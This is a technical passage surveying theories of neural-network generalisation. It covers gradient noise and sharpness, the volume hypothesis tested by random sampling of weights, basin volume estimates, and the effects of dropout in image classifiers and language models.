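When both outputs are equally noisy, this expression is proportional to the trace, so SGD reaches the flattest solution. When output 2 has little noise, a large q₂ adds little to the gradient but still adds to the curvature. SGD can then make the gradient less noisy by increasing q₂ and shrinking p₂. If the noise has standard deviation 1 for output 1 and 0.1 for output 2, SGD reaches a solution with trace 18.7. If the standard deviation for output 2 is 0.01 instead, the trace is 146.

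Xu and colleagues found the same tendency in non-linear networks, including transformers. More uneven label noise led to sharper solutions, and sharpness stopped rising when they switched from SGD to full-batch gradient descent partway through training.

These results concern sharpness, not test error. In the two-output example, every solution computes the same function, so the sharp ones predict new data as well as the flat ones. In *Beyond Sharpness*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that the expected generalisation gap is positively related to the size of the gradient noise. Their measure of this noise also correlated with generalisation more strongly than sharpness did, especially in transformers. Together with the results on the gradient penalty and on SAM with small groups, this makes disagreement between examples a plausible alternative to curvature as an explanation for generalisation,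 though none of these experiments varied one while holding the other fixed.

### How a theory of optimisation can bear on test error

In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers judge optimisers too much by speed and too little by the solutions they reach. One of their examples compares SGD and AdamW (Adam with a form of weight decay) with Shampoo, an optimiser that accounts for how changing one weight affects the gradient for another. They trained small networks on three versions of MNIST in sequence, each with the pixels rearranged differently. Networks trained with Shampoo forgot less of the earlier versions. Their hidden layers also used fewer independent directions, even when all the optimisers started from the same weights.

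Pascanu and colleagues say that in convex problems, unlike in neural networks, the optimiser affects only the speed of training. This is true when a convex problem has a single solution, but when it has many, the optimiser can also affect which one training reaches. In the earlier linear model with loss ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)², gradient descent from (0, 0) ends at (0.5, 0.5). An optimiser that multiplies the gradient for w₁ by 4 changes w₁ four times as much as w₂ at every step, so from the same point it ends at (0.8, 0.2).

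With a learning rate of 0.25 for gradient descent and 0.1 for the modified optimiser, the training error halves at every step in both cases, and the training-loss curves are identical. If the true weights are (1, 0), the expected squared test error is 0.5 for gradient descent and 0.08 for the modified optimiser. If they are (0.5, 0.5), the errors are 0 and 0.18.

A theorem about where these two optimisers end can distinguish them, because it predicts (0.5, 0.5) for one and (0.8, 0.2) for the other, but a theorem about how fast the loss falls cannot. Predicting test error from these endpoints also requires a reason, based on knowledge of the data, to expect that the first input matters more than the second.

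## Random sampling of weights and the volume of minima

Nearly all the experiments in the previous section compared gradient-based methods with each other, so they could not show how much following gradients contributes to generalisation. A more radical test uses no optimiser. According to the volume hypothesis, weights that generalise well occupy most of the volume of weight space that fits the training data. If so, almost any method that fits the training data will find weights that generalise well, and the shape of the landscape explains generalisation without SGD's implicit bias.

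Huang, Emam and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, reported some early support. They trained an image classifier with 13 methods, 11 of them gradient-based, and every version generalised far better than a linear model. They attributed this largely to the geometry of the loss. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, proposed the volume hypothesis and tested it by drawing weights at random.

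### Volume in many dimensions

When a network has many weights, small differences in the width of basins (regions of low training loss around a solution) produce enormous differences in their volume. If two basins have the same shape but one is twice as wide in each of N directions, the wider one has 2ᴺ times the volume. That is a factor of 4 for two weights and about 10³⁰¹⁰ for 10,000 weights. With 10,000 weights, even a basin that is only 1% wider in every direction has about 10⁴³ times the volume.

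Volume depends on the curvature in every direction, so a basin can be sharp as measured by its largest Hessian eigenvalue and still have a large volume. The width of a basin along an eigenvector is roughly proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue. If one basin has 100 times the curvature of another in ten directions, it is a tenth as wide in each, which divides its volume by 10¹⁰. If it is also 1% wider in the other 9,990 directions, its volume is still about 10³³ times larger, even though its largest eigenvalue is much higher.

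Some researchers use "volume" to mean the volume of a single basin. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, mean the total volume of all the weights that fit the training data and have a given test accuracy, however many basins they occupy. Only this total volume predicts what random sampling will find. If one basin of volume 1,000 generalises badly and a million basins of volume 1 generalise well, the largest basin is a bad one, but a random draw from the fitting weights generalises well 99.9% of the time.

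### Guess and check

Chiang and colleagues' "guess and check" method draws every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, keeps the network if it classifies every training example correctly, and otherwise draws again. No draw depends on an earlier one, so the networks it keeps are a uniform sample of all the weight settings in that range that fit the training data. The average test accuracy of these networks shows how well a typical solution generalises.

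The method takes a very large amount of computation. Random guessing gets n two-class labels right with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is 1 in 65,536 for 16 examples and 1 in 4.3 billion for 32. Randomly sampled networks don't behave like random guesses, but the computation needed to sample them also grows exponentially with n.

Chiang and colleagues used between 2 and 32 training images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. Their network was LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights. It could fit the training images and still misclassify 10,000 test images, so very bad solutions existed. The randomly drawn networks nevertheless did much better than linear models, and about as well as SGD-trained networks with a similar training loss.

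Restricting the comparison to networks with similar losses made a large difference. Enlarging the weights can lower the logistic loss without changing any classification, so Chiang and colleagues normalised each layer's weights before computing the loss. They then grouped the networks by normalised loss and compared SGD with random sampling within each group. In their talk *Loss landscape is all you need*, they acknowledged that SGD would perform "much much better" without this grouping, because most random solutions had higher losses. If SGD generalises well partly because it reaches solutions with low normalised loss, comparing it only with the few random networks that match that loss understates its contribution.

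Chiang and colleagues also tried two gradient-free searches on larger training sets. One of these searches changes a single weight at a time. The resulting networks generalised about as well as those trained with SGD. But each step starts from earlier weights, so the searches do not sample uniformly from the weights that fit the training data, and Chiang and colleagues noted that these results do not directly support the volume hypothesis.

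### Corrected initialisation and loss scaling

In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) found that the original comparison had also put SGD at a disadvantage. Chiang and colleagues had started SGD from weights between −1 and 1, large enough to produce very large outputs. Once such a network gets every training label right, its logistic loss and gradients are tiny, so SGD effectively stops, even if some training examples are still close to the decision boundary.

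Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment with 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, collecting 2,000 networks that fit these images for each method. With the original initialisation, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. With a standard initialisation, which scales each layer's weights to suit its size, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess and check did not improve, because rescaling a layer of this network changes the size of the outputs but not the predicted class.

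Running SGD from randomly drawn networks that already fitted every training image improved test accuracy in almost all cases. With so few training examples, solutions that generalise as well as SGD's therefore make up only a small part of the volume of weights that fit the training data.

The choice of loss normalisation also affects conclusions about network size. Chiang and colleagues reported that wider random networks generalise better at a given normalised loss. The trend reversed when Peleg and Hein used a normalisation based on how quickly the network's output changes with its input. They therefore relied mainly on average test accuracy, which needs no normalisation.

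By that measure, widening the network hardly affected random solutions but improved those found by SGD, which also separated the classes by larger margins. Adding layers made random solutions worse and made SGD solutions either worse or no different. Peleg and Hein attributed the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture. They used at most 32 training examples and did not claim that depth is harmful when data is plentiful.

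### Theorems about random solutions

More data should help random sampling. Let p be the probability that a single random draw computes the right function. Guess and check then needs at most about 1/p draws on average, so in effect it chooses from about 1/p candidate functions. Pakman and colleagues explain that this leads to a standard bound on test error, of roughly

ln(1/p)/n

for n training examples. If p is one in a billion, the bound is about 0.65 for 32 examples and 0.035 for 600. The argument resembles the description-length bound, with shorter descriptions for functions that more of the weight space computes.

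In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) proved a bound of this kind for ReLU networks with continuous weights. Their theorem assumes that a small network, with w neurons in each of d layers, can explain the data. The sampled network is larger, with W neurons in each of D layers.

The large network can imitate the small one by using w neurons in each layer. The weights into those neurons must be close to particular values, which are zero for connections from unused neurons. That constrains about wW weights per layer, or wWD in total. Most other weights can take any allowed value, because they affect only unused neurons. With w = 10, W = 1,000 and D = 5, only about 50,000 of the 5 million weights are constrained, so the small network corresponds to a comparatively large volume of fitting weights.

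Ignoring logarithms and constants, the resulting bound on the error rate is wdWD/n. The extra factor of d is needed because small errors in the constrained weights can grow from layer to layer. If the small network has three layers, a useful guarantee in this case would require well over 150,000 training examples. That is far fewer than a bound based on all 5 million weights would require, but still far from the conditions of the sampling experiments.

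Madhow and Wang also allowed some training labels to be wrong. If a fixed share ε is wrong and the network's depth grows suitably with the data, the bound is of order Wε. For W = 1,000, wrong labels on 0.1% of the examples bring Wε to 1, and the bound then guarantees nothing. Even without wrong labels, the theorem applies only to data that a small network can explain.

Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved that the success of random sampling can depend on the architecture. They studied matrix factorisation, where the task is to recover a matrix from partial information by writing it as a product of weight matrices. With randomly sampled weights, generalisation becomes no better than chance as the width of the factors increases, but improves as the number of factors increases.

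A 2×2 matrix illustrates why. Suppose the top row is (1, 2), the bottom-left entry is 3, and the task is to predict the fourth entry. If the true matrix has rank one, meaning its rows are multiples of each other, the fourth entry is 6. The product of two very wide random matrices, suitably scaled, has nearly independent entries, so knowing three of them barely helps predict the fourth. The product of many random matrices is usually close to rank one, so its fourth entry is likely to be near 6. Depth helps here because the true matrix has low rank.

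These effects differ from those in Peleg and Hein's image experiments, where increasing depth harmed random sampling but increasing width did not. The architecture favours certain functions, and whether they generalise depends on the task.

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) made a related objection to the phrase "loss landscape". They reproduced the findings of Chiang and colleagues with squared loss instead of logistic loss, but could not do so with an architecture designed to have no preference for simple functions. They concluded that the important factor is how the weights represent functions, rather than the loss. The landscape depends on both, so we cannot identify the cause from its shape alone.

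### Counting networks with binary weights

To study larger training sets, Pakman and colleagues replaced guess and check with the Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists developed to count the states of a system at each energy. They used networks in which every weight is either 1 or −1, so that volume is simply a number of weight settings. Let g(A, Q) be the number of settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. The algorithm estimates g, up to a constant factor, as follows:

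1. Set every estimate g(A, Q) to 1 and choose a factor f, initially about 2.718.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, typically between three and nine, and compute the new accuracies A′ and Q′.
3. Accept the change with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or always if this ratio exceeds 1. Otherwise undo it.
4. Multiply the estimate for the current pair of accuracies by f, which makes the algorithm less likely to return there.
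5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the algorithm has visited all the pairs about equally often. Then replace f with its square root and continue, stopping when f is very close to 1.

The search would mostly visit common pairs of accuracies, so their estimates must rise until the visits even out. To save time, Pakman and colleagues counted only networks with at most five training errors and a limited range of test accuracies. They ran several searches over overlapping ranges and sometimes exchanged networks between searches. The longest run took 645 hours.

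They then found the test accuracy at which g was largest among networks with no training errors. The counts fell so steeply on either side of this peak that a network picked at random from this group would almost certainly have a test accuracy close to it. The base network had about 76,000 weights, the deeper one slightly more, and the wider one about 152,000. Each cell in the table gives test accuracy in per cent for random sampling, full-batch gradient descent and SGD, in that order.

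| Data and network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 58.7 / 55.9 | 66.6 / 83.2 / 78.3 | 75.0 / 88.5 / 81.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 / 46.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 / 77.0 | 72.9 / 85.5 / 80.0 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 / 58.0 | 68.7 / 84.1 / 83.6 | 77.1 / 89.0 / 87.3 |
| FashionMNIST, base | 31.7 / 58.8 / 56.3 | 62.1 / 76.5 / 69.4 | 67.3 / 76.4 / 75.7 |
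| FashionMNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 / 49.9 | 61.5 / 72.8 / 67.6 | 65.6 / 71.0 / 72.4 |
| FashionMNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 / 59.0 | 62.0 / 77.5 / 76.9 | 68.1 / 79.6 / 79.8 |

SGD's average advantage over random sampling was 23 percentage points with 30 examples, 10 with 300 and 8 with 600, although the gap grew slightly between 300 and 600 in three of the six cases. Pakman and colleagues concluded that the optimiser matters most when data is scarce, and that the architecture matters more as the amount of data grows.

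The conclusion is less clear if one compares the ratio of error rates. On MNIST, with 30 examples, random sampling made about 1.6 to 1.7 times as many test errors as full-batch gradient descent, but with 600 it made 1.9 to 2.2 times as many. On FashionMNIST, the ratio fell for all three networks. Gaps in percentage points tend to shrink as both methods approach 100% accuracy, so part of the narrowing on MNIST may reflect higher accuracy.

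Binary weights are also harder to train with gradients. SGD's accuracy often varied by several points between runs, and full-batch gradient descent usually did better. A well-tuned optimiser could therefore have a larger advantage in an ordinary network.

### Evidence for a high-entropy advantage

In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) obtained results more favourable to the volume hypothesis. They used methods adapted from molecular simulation to estimate a network's entropy, meaning the logarithm of the volume of weights with a given training loss and test performance. Across four tasks, typical networks with low training loss generally did better on test data than networks trained with SGD. The advantage was larger in narrow networks, and in one example it disappeared when the network was wide enough.

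Pakman and colleagues suggest that Yang and colleagues' results differ from Peleg and Hein's because Yang and colleagues used more data. The results for binary networks only partly support this, because SGD's lead narrowed with more data but was still 6.7 to 11.7 points with 600 examples. The studies also used different networks and kinds of weights. Yang and colleagues looked at networks with low training loss, while Pakman and colleagues looked at all networks without training errors. Restricting the comparison to low losses may favour random sampling, as in the experiments by Chiang and colleagues.

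Pakman and colleagues also doubt that volume is a fundamental explanation of generalisation. A solution counts as good only if it performs well on new data, so saying that good solutions fill most of the space partly restates what needs explaining. They attribute the large volume of good solutions to the architecture's bias towards simple functions.

### Estimating the volume of a basin

Random sampling is impossible with thousands of training images, but one can still estimate the volume of the basin around a single solution. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, used a method from Huang and colleagues. They started at a trained network and moved in 500 random directions, with the change in each weight scaled to the overall size of the weights in its layer or filter. In each direction, they measured the distance r at which the training loss rose above a threshold,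 usually 0.1. For N weights, the estimated volume is

V = (volume of the unit ball in N dimensions) × (average of rᴺ).

The estimate has three main weaknesses:

- It covers only points that a straight line from the solution can reach without leaving the basin. The true region can curve and may be infinite, as in the one-neuron network with ab = 1.
- Raising r to the power N lets the largest distance dominate the average. Fan and colleagues' MNIST network had about 235,000 weights, so a distance 0.1% longer counts about 10¹⁰² times as much. One unusually flat direction can make a small basin look large, and trying more directions almost always raises the estimate.
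- Rescaling the layers can change the estimate without changing the network's function. Scaling each perturbation to the size of the weights reduces this problem but may not remove it.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, avoided infinite volumes by measuring the probability that random initialisation produces weights in the region. They also improved the choice of directions.

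Fan and colleagues argue that their simpler method is good enough for comparing basins that differ greatly in size. Using 50 directions instead of 500, or a lower loss threshold, gave the same overall trends. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, most of the individual distances differed in the same way as the estimated volumes, so the comparison did not depend only on a few directions.

### More data and smaller basins

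Fan and colleagues trained networks on a base set of images plus extra mislabelled images. These networks still fitted the base set but generalised poorly. In the landscape of the base set alone, their basins were much smaller than those of networks trained normally. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, adding mislabelled images equal to about 3% of the base set was enough to make a visible difference, with a few exceptions on CIFAR-10. The smaller basins agree with the volume hypothesis, since training on the base set alone does not normally find these bad solutions.

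They then added correctly labelled data instead. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images also fits any 60 of them, so one can compare it with a network trained only on those 60 in the loss landscape of those 60 images. The network trained on all the images had higher test accuracy (97.7% compared with 67.5%) but a smaller, sharper basin.

Basins also shrank when Fan and colleagues measured each network on its own training set. For the image tasks, the largest distance r was roughly proportional to Dᵅ, where D is the number of training examples and α is negative. The last column below gives the change in r this formula implies for 1,000 times as much data.

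| Network and data | Test accuracy, 0.1% of the data | Test accuracy, all the data | α | Distance r with 1,000 times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 67.5% | 97.7% | −0.18 | 28% of original |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 70.5% | 99.1% | −0.09 | 55% of original |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 19.7% | 52.8% | −0.34 | 10% of original |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 23.0% | 75.5% | −0.23 | 20% of original |

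In these experiments, networks trained on more data lie in smaller, sharper basins, whether the loss is measured on the same small training set or on each network's own training set. Flatness therefore cannot explain why more data helps here, since that would require more data to lead to larger, flatter basins.

More data helps by ruling out solutions that fitted the smaller set but are wrong elsewhere. In the earlier two-weight model with true weights (1, 0), every point on the line w₁ + w₂ = 1 fitted the single training example. Adding the input (1, −1), with answer 1, leaves only (1, 0), and the region of low loss shrinks from an infinitely long strip to a small disc. Gradient descent from (0, 0) then ends at (1, 0) instead of (0.5, 0.5), and the expected squared test error falls from 0.5 to 0.

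Fan and colleagues propose a similar account for image classifiers. Training on a small dataset finds a large basin that generalises only moderately well. Adding examples shrinks or removes that basin, so that a relatively small basin that generalises better becomes the largest one left. Adding wrongly labelled data shrank basins even more than adding the same amount of correctly labelled data, so a small basin is not in itself a sign of good generalisation.

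Flatness may still help distinguish between solutions trained on the same data. Fan and colleagues found that sharpness-aware minimisation and small batches led to larger basins and better test accuracy. On MNIST, however, sharpness-aware minimisation raised accuracy by only 0.3 points with 60 images and 0.1 points with the full dataset, while increasing the data from 60 images to the full dataset raised it by 30 points.

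Training did not always find the largest basin on two other tasks: a swiss roll, in which the classes form spirals, and arithmetic modulo 97. With enough training data, the basins it found were sometimes smaller than those of networks trained on even more data. In the arithmetic task, basins also shrank steadily during grokking, while test accuracy eventually rose. Han and colleagues had found the opposite trend with their relative flatness measure, using a different network.

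Fan and colleagues suggest that these small basins may be so numerous that their total volume is large. This would reconcile the exceptions with the volume hypothesis, but volume estimates for single basins cannot test the suggestion because they do not show how many similar basins exist.

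## Dropout

Unlike random sampling, which replaces the optimiser, dropout keeps the optimiser and changes the training loss. At each training step it switches off a random selection of neurons, so the network has to give good answers without relying on any particular one. Hinton and colleagues introduced the method in 2012, and *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) gave the standard account of it. Dropout became routine in training image classifiers, but developers of large language models mostly stopped using it.

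### The algorithm

Let p be the probability of keeping a neuron. Training with dropout repeats the first three steps below, and the fourth applies afterwards.

1. For each training example, draw a new random mask, which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently for each neuron.
2. Multiply each neuron's output by its mask and divide by p. With p = 0.5, a neuron whose output is 3 passes on either 6 or 0, which averages 3.
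3. Compute the loss and its gradient for this thinned network, and update the weights.
4. At test time, use all the neurons, with no masks and no division by p.

Srivastava and colleagues described an equivalent version that does not rescale the kept outputs during training and instead multiplies the weights by p, the probability of keeping a neuron, at test time. They usually used p = 0.5 for hidden neurons and p = 0.8 for inputs. Later papers mostly report the drop rate, 1 − p.

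A network with n neurons contains 2ⁿ thinned networks, all sharing the same weights. The full network approximates the average of their predictions with little computation. On MNIST, Srivastava and colleagues had to average about 50 sampled networks to match the full network's test error.

Training with dropout minimises the average loss over all possible masks, which is a different function from the ordinary training loss. A theorem about the ordinary loss landscape therefore does not describe training with dropout. For example, a proof that gradient descent reaches zero training loss does not apply, because weights that fit every example with all the neurons present usually make errors when some are missing.

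### Dropout in linear regression

In linear regression one can work out the new loss exactly. With masks mᵢ on the inputs, the prediction is Σ wᵢxᵢmᵢ/p. Each factor mᵢ/p has mean 1 and variance (1 − p)/p, so the prediction has mean w·x and variance ((1 − p)/p) Σ wᵢ²xᵢ². The expected squared error is the squared error of the mean prediction plus this variance. Averaging over the training examples gives

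L_drop(w) = L(w) + ((1 − p)/p) Σ aᵢwᵢ²,

where L is the ordinary mean squared error and aᵢ is the mean of xᵢ² over the training set. The extra term resembles weight decay, except that it penalises a weight more if its input tends to be large.

Take the earlier two-weight model, with the single training example x = (1, 1) and y = 1, and leave out the factor of ½ in its loss. With p = 0.5, the new loss is

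(1 − w₁ − w₂)² + w₁² + w₂².

Dropout raises the Hessian's eigenvalues from 4 and 0 to 6 and 2. It also replaces the line of solutions that fit the training example exactly with a single minimum at (1/3, 1/3), where the squared error on that example is 1/9.

Suppose again that the true weights are (1, 0) and the labels have no noise. Starting from (0, 0), gradient descent without dropout has a test error of 0.5. With dropout it reaches (1/3, 1/3), where the test error is (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9. Dropout therefore raises test error as well as training error. Starting from (5, 0), however, gradient descent without dropout reaches (3, −2), where the test error is 8. Dropout still leads to (1/3, 1/3), so it reduces the test error from 8 to 5/9.

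In this model the dropout penalty equals average-case adaptive sharpness. Multiplying an input by a random factor changes the prediction as much as multiplying its weight by that factor, and for squared loss only the variance of the factor matters. Dropout thus minimises the training loss plus a measure of sharpness that does not change when the inputs are rescaled. The example with true weights (1, 0) shows that lowering this sharpness can raise test error.

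### Noisy labels and rare inputs

Dropout gives lower test error in the same model when the labels are noisy enough. Suppose the training label y is 1 plus noise with mean zero and variance s². Gradient descent from (0, 0) reaches (y/2, y/2) without dropout and (y/3, y/3) with dropout at p = 0.5. The smaller weights reduce the effect of the label noise on predictions. The expected test error, measured against noiseless answers, is ½ + ½s² without dropout and 5/9 + (2/9)s² with it.

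| Noise variance s² | Test error without dropout | Test error with p = 0.5 | Best p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 1 (no dropout) |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.33 |

The best keep probability here is 1/(1 + 2s²), so the best dropout rate rises as labels get noisier. In *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, Mori and Mignacco (2025) proved a similar result for networks with one hidden layer, trained on a stream of new examples. They attribute part of the benefit to weaker correlations between hidden neurons. *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (2025) explains that, without dropout, two neurons receive the same noise at every step, so their errors become similar and add up. Dropout sometimes trains one without the other, which makes their errors more likely to cancel.

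Dropout also works better than weight decay for some inputs. Suppose one input is 1 on 1% of the examples and 0 on the rest, and its true weight is 1. Ignoring the other inputs, weight decay with a penalty of w² minimises 0.01(1 − w)² + w² and shrinks the weight to about 0.01. Dropout with p = 0.5 minimises 0.01(1 − w)² + 0.01w² and shrinks the weight only to 0.5, the same weight it would give an input that is always 1. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) concludes that in logistic regression dropout should beat weight decay on inputs that are rare but informative, such as unusual words in a document. However, *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout* (2014) constructs some data distributions that provably suit dropout better and others that suit weight decay better.

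### Early results on images, speech and text

Srivastava and colleagues found that dropout lowered test error on every data set they tried. The MNIST networks in the table used weight decay, both with and without dropout. Reuters is a set of news articles to sort by topic.

| Data | Test error without dropout | Test error with dropout | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.62% | 1.25% | 23% |
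| SVHN | 3.95% | 2.55% | 35% |
| CIFAR-10 | 14.98% | 12.61% | 16% |
| CIFAR-100 | 43.48% | 37.20% | 14% |
| TIMIT (speech) | 23.4% | 21.8% | 7% |
| Reuters | 31.05% | 29.62% | 5% |

They suggested that dropout helped little on Reuters because 200,000 training articles left little overfitting to prevent. But SVHN has about 600,000 training images and showed the largest relative improvement, so the number of examples cannot be the whole reason. When they trained a fixed network on different numbers of MNIST images, dropout gave no benefit with 100 or 500, but the benefit grew with more data and eventually shrank. With very few images, the network could memorise them despite the masks, much as the ImageNet network described earlier fitted most of its random labels despite dropout.

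Srivastava and colleagues thought dropout worked mainly by preventing co-adaptation, in which neurons learn to correct each other's mistakes in ways that suit only the training examples. As evidence, they compared two autoencoders (networks that reproduce their input) trained on MNIST, one with dropout and one without. Individual neurons responded to recognisable strokes and edges only in the network trained with dropout. However, the two had similar test errors, so the comparison does not link the clearer features to better generalisation.

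### Separating the penalty from the noise

Dropout also makes training noisier, because each step uses a random mask instead of the average over all masks. *Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models* (2024) notes that the link with weight decay comes from averaging over the masks, and that most theory leaves out the noise. In the two-weight example, the prediction at the minimum, (1/3, 1/3), is 4/3 when both inputs are present and 2/3 when one is missing. A step with both inputs pushes both weights down, and a step with one input pushes that input's weight up, so individual steps keep moving the weights even at the minimum.

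Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, separated dropout's effect on the expected loss from the effect of the noise it adds to the gradient. For each training example they drew k masks instead of one and averaged the losses. This leaves the expected loss unchanged but divides the variance of the dropout noise in the gradient by k. If dropout worked only by changing the expected loss, k should make little difference to test performance.

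They trained LSTMs, which read text one word at a time, to predict the next word in two small collections of text, Penn Treebank (about 0.9 million words and symbols) and WikiText-2 (about 2.1 million). The table gives the best validation perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.

| Training method | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 122.16 | 144.12 |
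| Best weight decay | 112.04 | 137.50 |
| Dropout, 32 masks per example | 89.12 | 98.10 |
| Dropout, 8 masks per example | 83.82 | 95.91 |
| Dropout, 1 mask per example (standard) | 73.76 | 90.97 |
| Dropout, 8 masks, with noise added back | 74.49 | 90.87 |

With 32 masks nearly all the dropout noise is gone, but perplexity is still far lower than without regularisation, so the changed loss helps by itself. Going from 32 masks to one lowers perplexity further. Measured by the loss (the logarithm of perplexity), the noise accounts for about 37% of dropout's benefit on Penn Treebank and 16% on WikiText-2. Adding artificial noise of about the right size and shape to the eight-mask version restored the performance of standard dropout, which is good evidence that the noise caused the difference.

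Wei and colleagues also derived an approximate formula for the penalty in deep networks. For dropout on one hidden layer with outputs hⱼ, a second-order expansion of the loss ℓ gives

((1 − p)/2p) Σ hⱼ² ∂²ℓ/∂hⱼ².

In linear regression, with the inputs in place of hⱼ, this is the penalty derived above. In a deep network it measures the curvature of the loss with respect to the hidden outputs, which is related to the curvature with respect to the weights but not identical to it. For a classifier, if a less important part of the formula is dropped, the penalty falls most heavily on outputs to which the network assigns intermediate probabilities. On Penn Treebank, this weighted penalty reached a perplexity of 84.52, whereas a version that treated all outputs equally reached 108.76, hardly better than weight decay. Combining the weighted penalty with artificial noise gave 72.99, slightly better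 than dropout.

With more data, the noise from dropout stopped helping, but the change dropout makes to the loss still helped. On a fifth of WikiText-103, a transformer reached a perplexity of 46.05 with standard dropout and 47.40 with four masks per example, which reduce the noise. On the full dataset of about 103 million words and symbols, it reached 23.39 with standard dropout, 23.14 with four masks and 29.45 without regularisation.

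The penalty can also fade as networks get wider. *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime* (2025) studies what happens as the number of hidden neurons, n, goes to infinity. In this limit, the penalty persists only if the keep probability shrinks in proportion to 1/n and the learning rate is also very small. At an ordinary keep probability such as 0.5, so many neurons remain that the effects of randomly dropping neurons average out.

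### Dropout at the start of training

So far dropout has seemed to trade a higher training loss for a smaller generalisation gap. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Dropout Reduces Underfitting*, found that it can also lower training loss if it is used only at the start of training. They trained small image classifiers on ImageNet, usually with dropout for the first 50 epochs. Each cell gives the final training loss and the validation accuracy.

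| Network | No dropout | Dropout throughout | Early dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | 3.443, 73.9% | 3.885, 67.9% | 3.394, 74.3% |
| Mixer-S | 3.635, 71.0% | 4.058, 67.1% | 3.591, 71.3% |
| Swin-F | 3.411, 74.3% | 3.717, 71.6% | 3.378, 74.7% |

The gains in accuracy were only 0.3 to 0.4 points, but they appeared in every network, each figure is an average of three runs, and the standard deviation between runs was typically about 0.14 points.

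To explain why early dropout helps, Liu, Xu and colleagues measured the angle between the gradient for a single batch and the gradient for the whole training set. Dropout made the batch gradients of ViT-T point closer to the full gradient for roughly the first 1,000 steps, and further from it after that. The early steps with dropout were also shorter, yet the weights ended up farther from their starting point, as expected if successive steps pointed in more similar directions. Early dropout stopped helping when they raised the batch size from 4,096 to 8,192, which fits this explanation because very large batches already give a good estimate of the full gradient.

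Larger networks needed the opposite schedule. Liu, Xu and colleagues trained ViT-B, a bigger version of ViT-T, with stochastic depth, which is a relative of dropout that skips whole layers. Removing stochastic depth lowered the training loss from 2.817 to 2.255 but reduced accuracy from 81.6% to 77.0%, a clear case of overfitting. Leaving it out for only the first 50 epochs gave 82.3% accuracy, higher than using it throughout, with almost the same training loss.

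Dropout therefore does not fit neatly into a division between methods that help optimisation and those that help generalisation. It improved ViT-T at least partly by lowering the training loss, while stochastic depth improved ViT-B despite raising that loss.

The best timing also varies between architectures. In a speech-recognition experiment in *Dropout Universality* (2026), concentrating dropout early in training lowered the test loss of a fully connected network by 0.136 (standard error 0.007) compared with uniform dropout. For a transformer, a different schedule lowered test loss by 0.036 (standard error 0.037), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

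### Language models trained on new or repeated text

The language models BERT, GPT-2 and T5, from 2018 and 2019, all used a drop rate of 0.1. Most later and larger models see nearly all of their training text only once, which leaves little generalisation gap for dropout to close. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) tested whether dropout still helps in that setting by training a BERT model and two Pythia models, with 160 million and 1.4 billion weights, for a single epoch at several drop rates.

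The models trained without dropout had lower loss on held-out text. They also did better on tests of grammar and question answering, and marginally better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. In the larger Pythia model, a drop rate of 0.15 hurt performance less than 0.3. Using dropout for only the first 35% of training also made the models worse, although early dropout has helped small image classifiers.

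The result changes when models see the same text many times. Xue, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *To Repeat or Not To Repeat*, trained T5 models to fill in missing pieces of web text. Some models saw about 34 billion tokens (words or parts of words) once. Others saw about 134 million tokens 256 times, so the total amount of training was the same. The table gives accuracy on held-out text.

| Training text | No dropout | With dropout |
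|---|---|---|
| 34 billion tokens, once | 64.5% | 63.6% |
| 134 million tokens, 256 times | 61.7% | 62.9% |

Dropout lowered performance by 0.9 points when the text was new and raised it by 1.2 points when the text was repeated. The gain made up for less than half of what the model lost by having less text. Adding dropout only after the first sixteenth of training worked better early on than using it throughout, and about as well by the end. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) had proposed a similar schedule, with no dropout in the first epoch and more as the data repeats. In Xue and colleagues' largest model, which had 2.8 billion weights, a dropout rate of 0.1 was too low to prevent a late decline, and 0.2 or 0.3 worked best.

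A related method, which randomly splits the training text into different tokens each time it appears, shows a similar crossover. Like dropout, it adds random variation without adding data. In the small language models tested in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026), it raised test loss by 0.021 bits per byte with one pass through the text and by 0.010 with four, but lowered it by 0.022 with eight and by 0.154 with sixteen.

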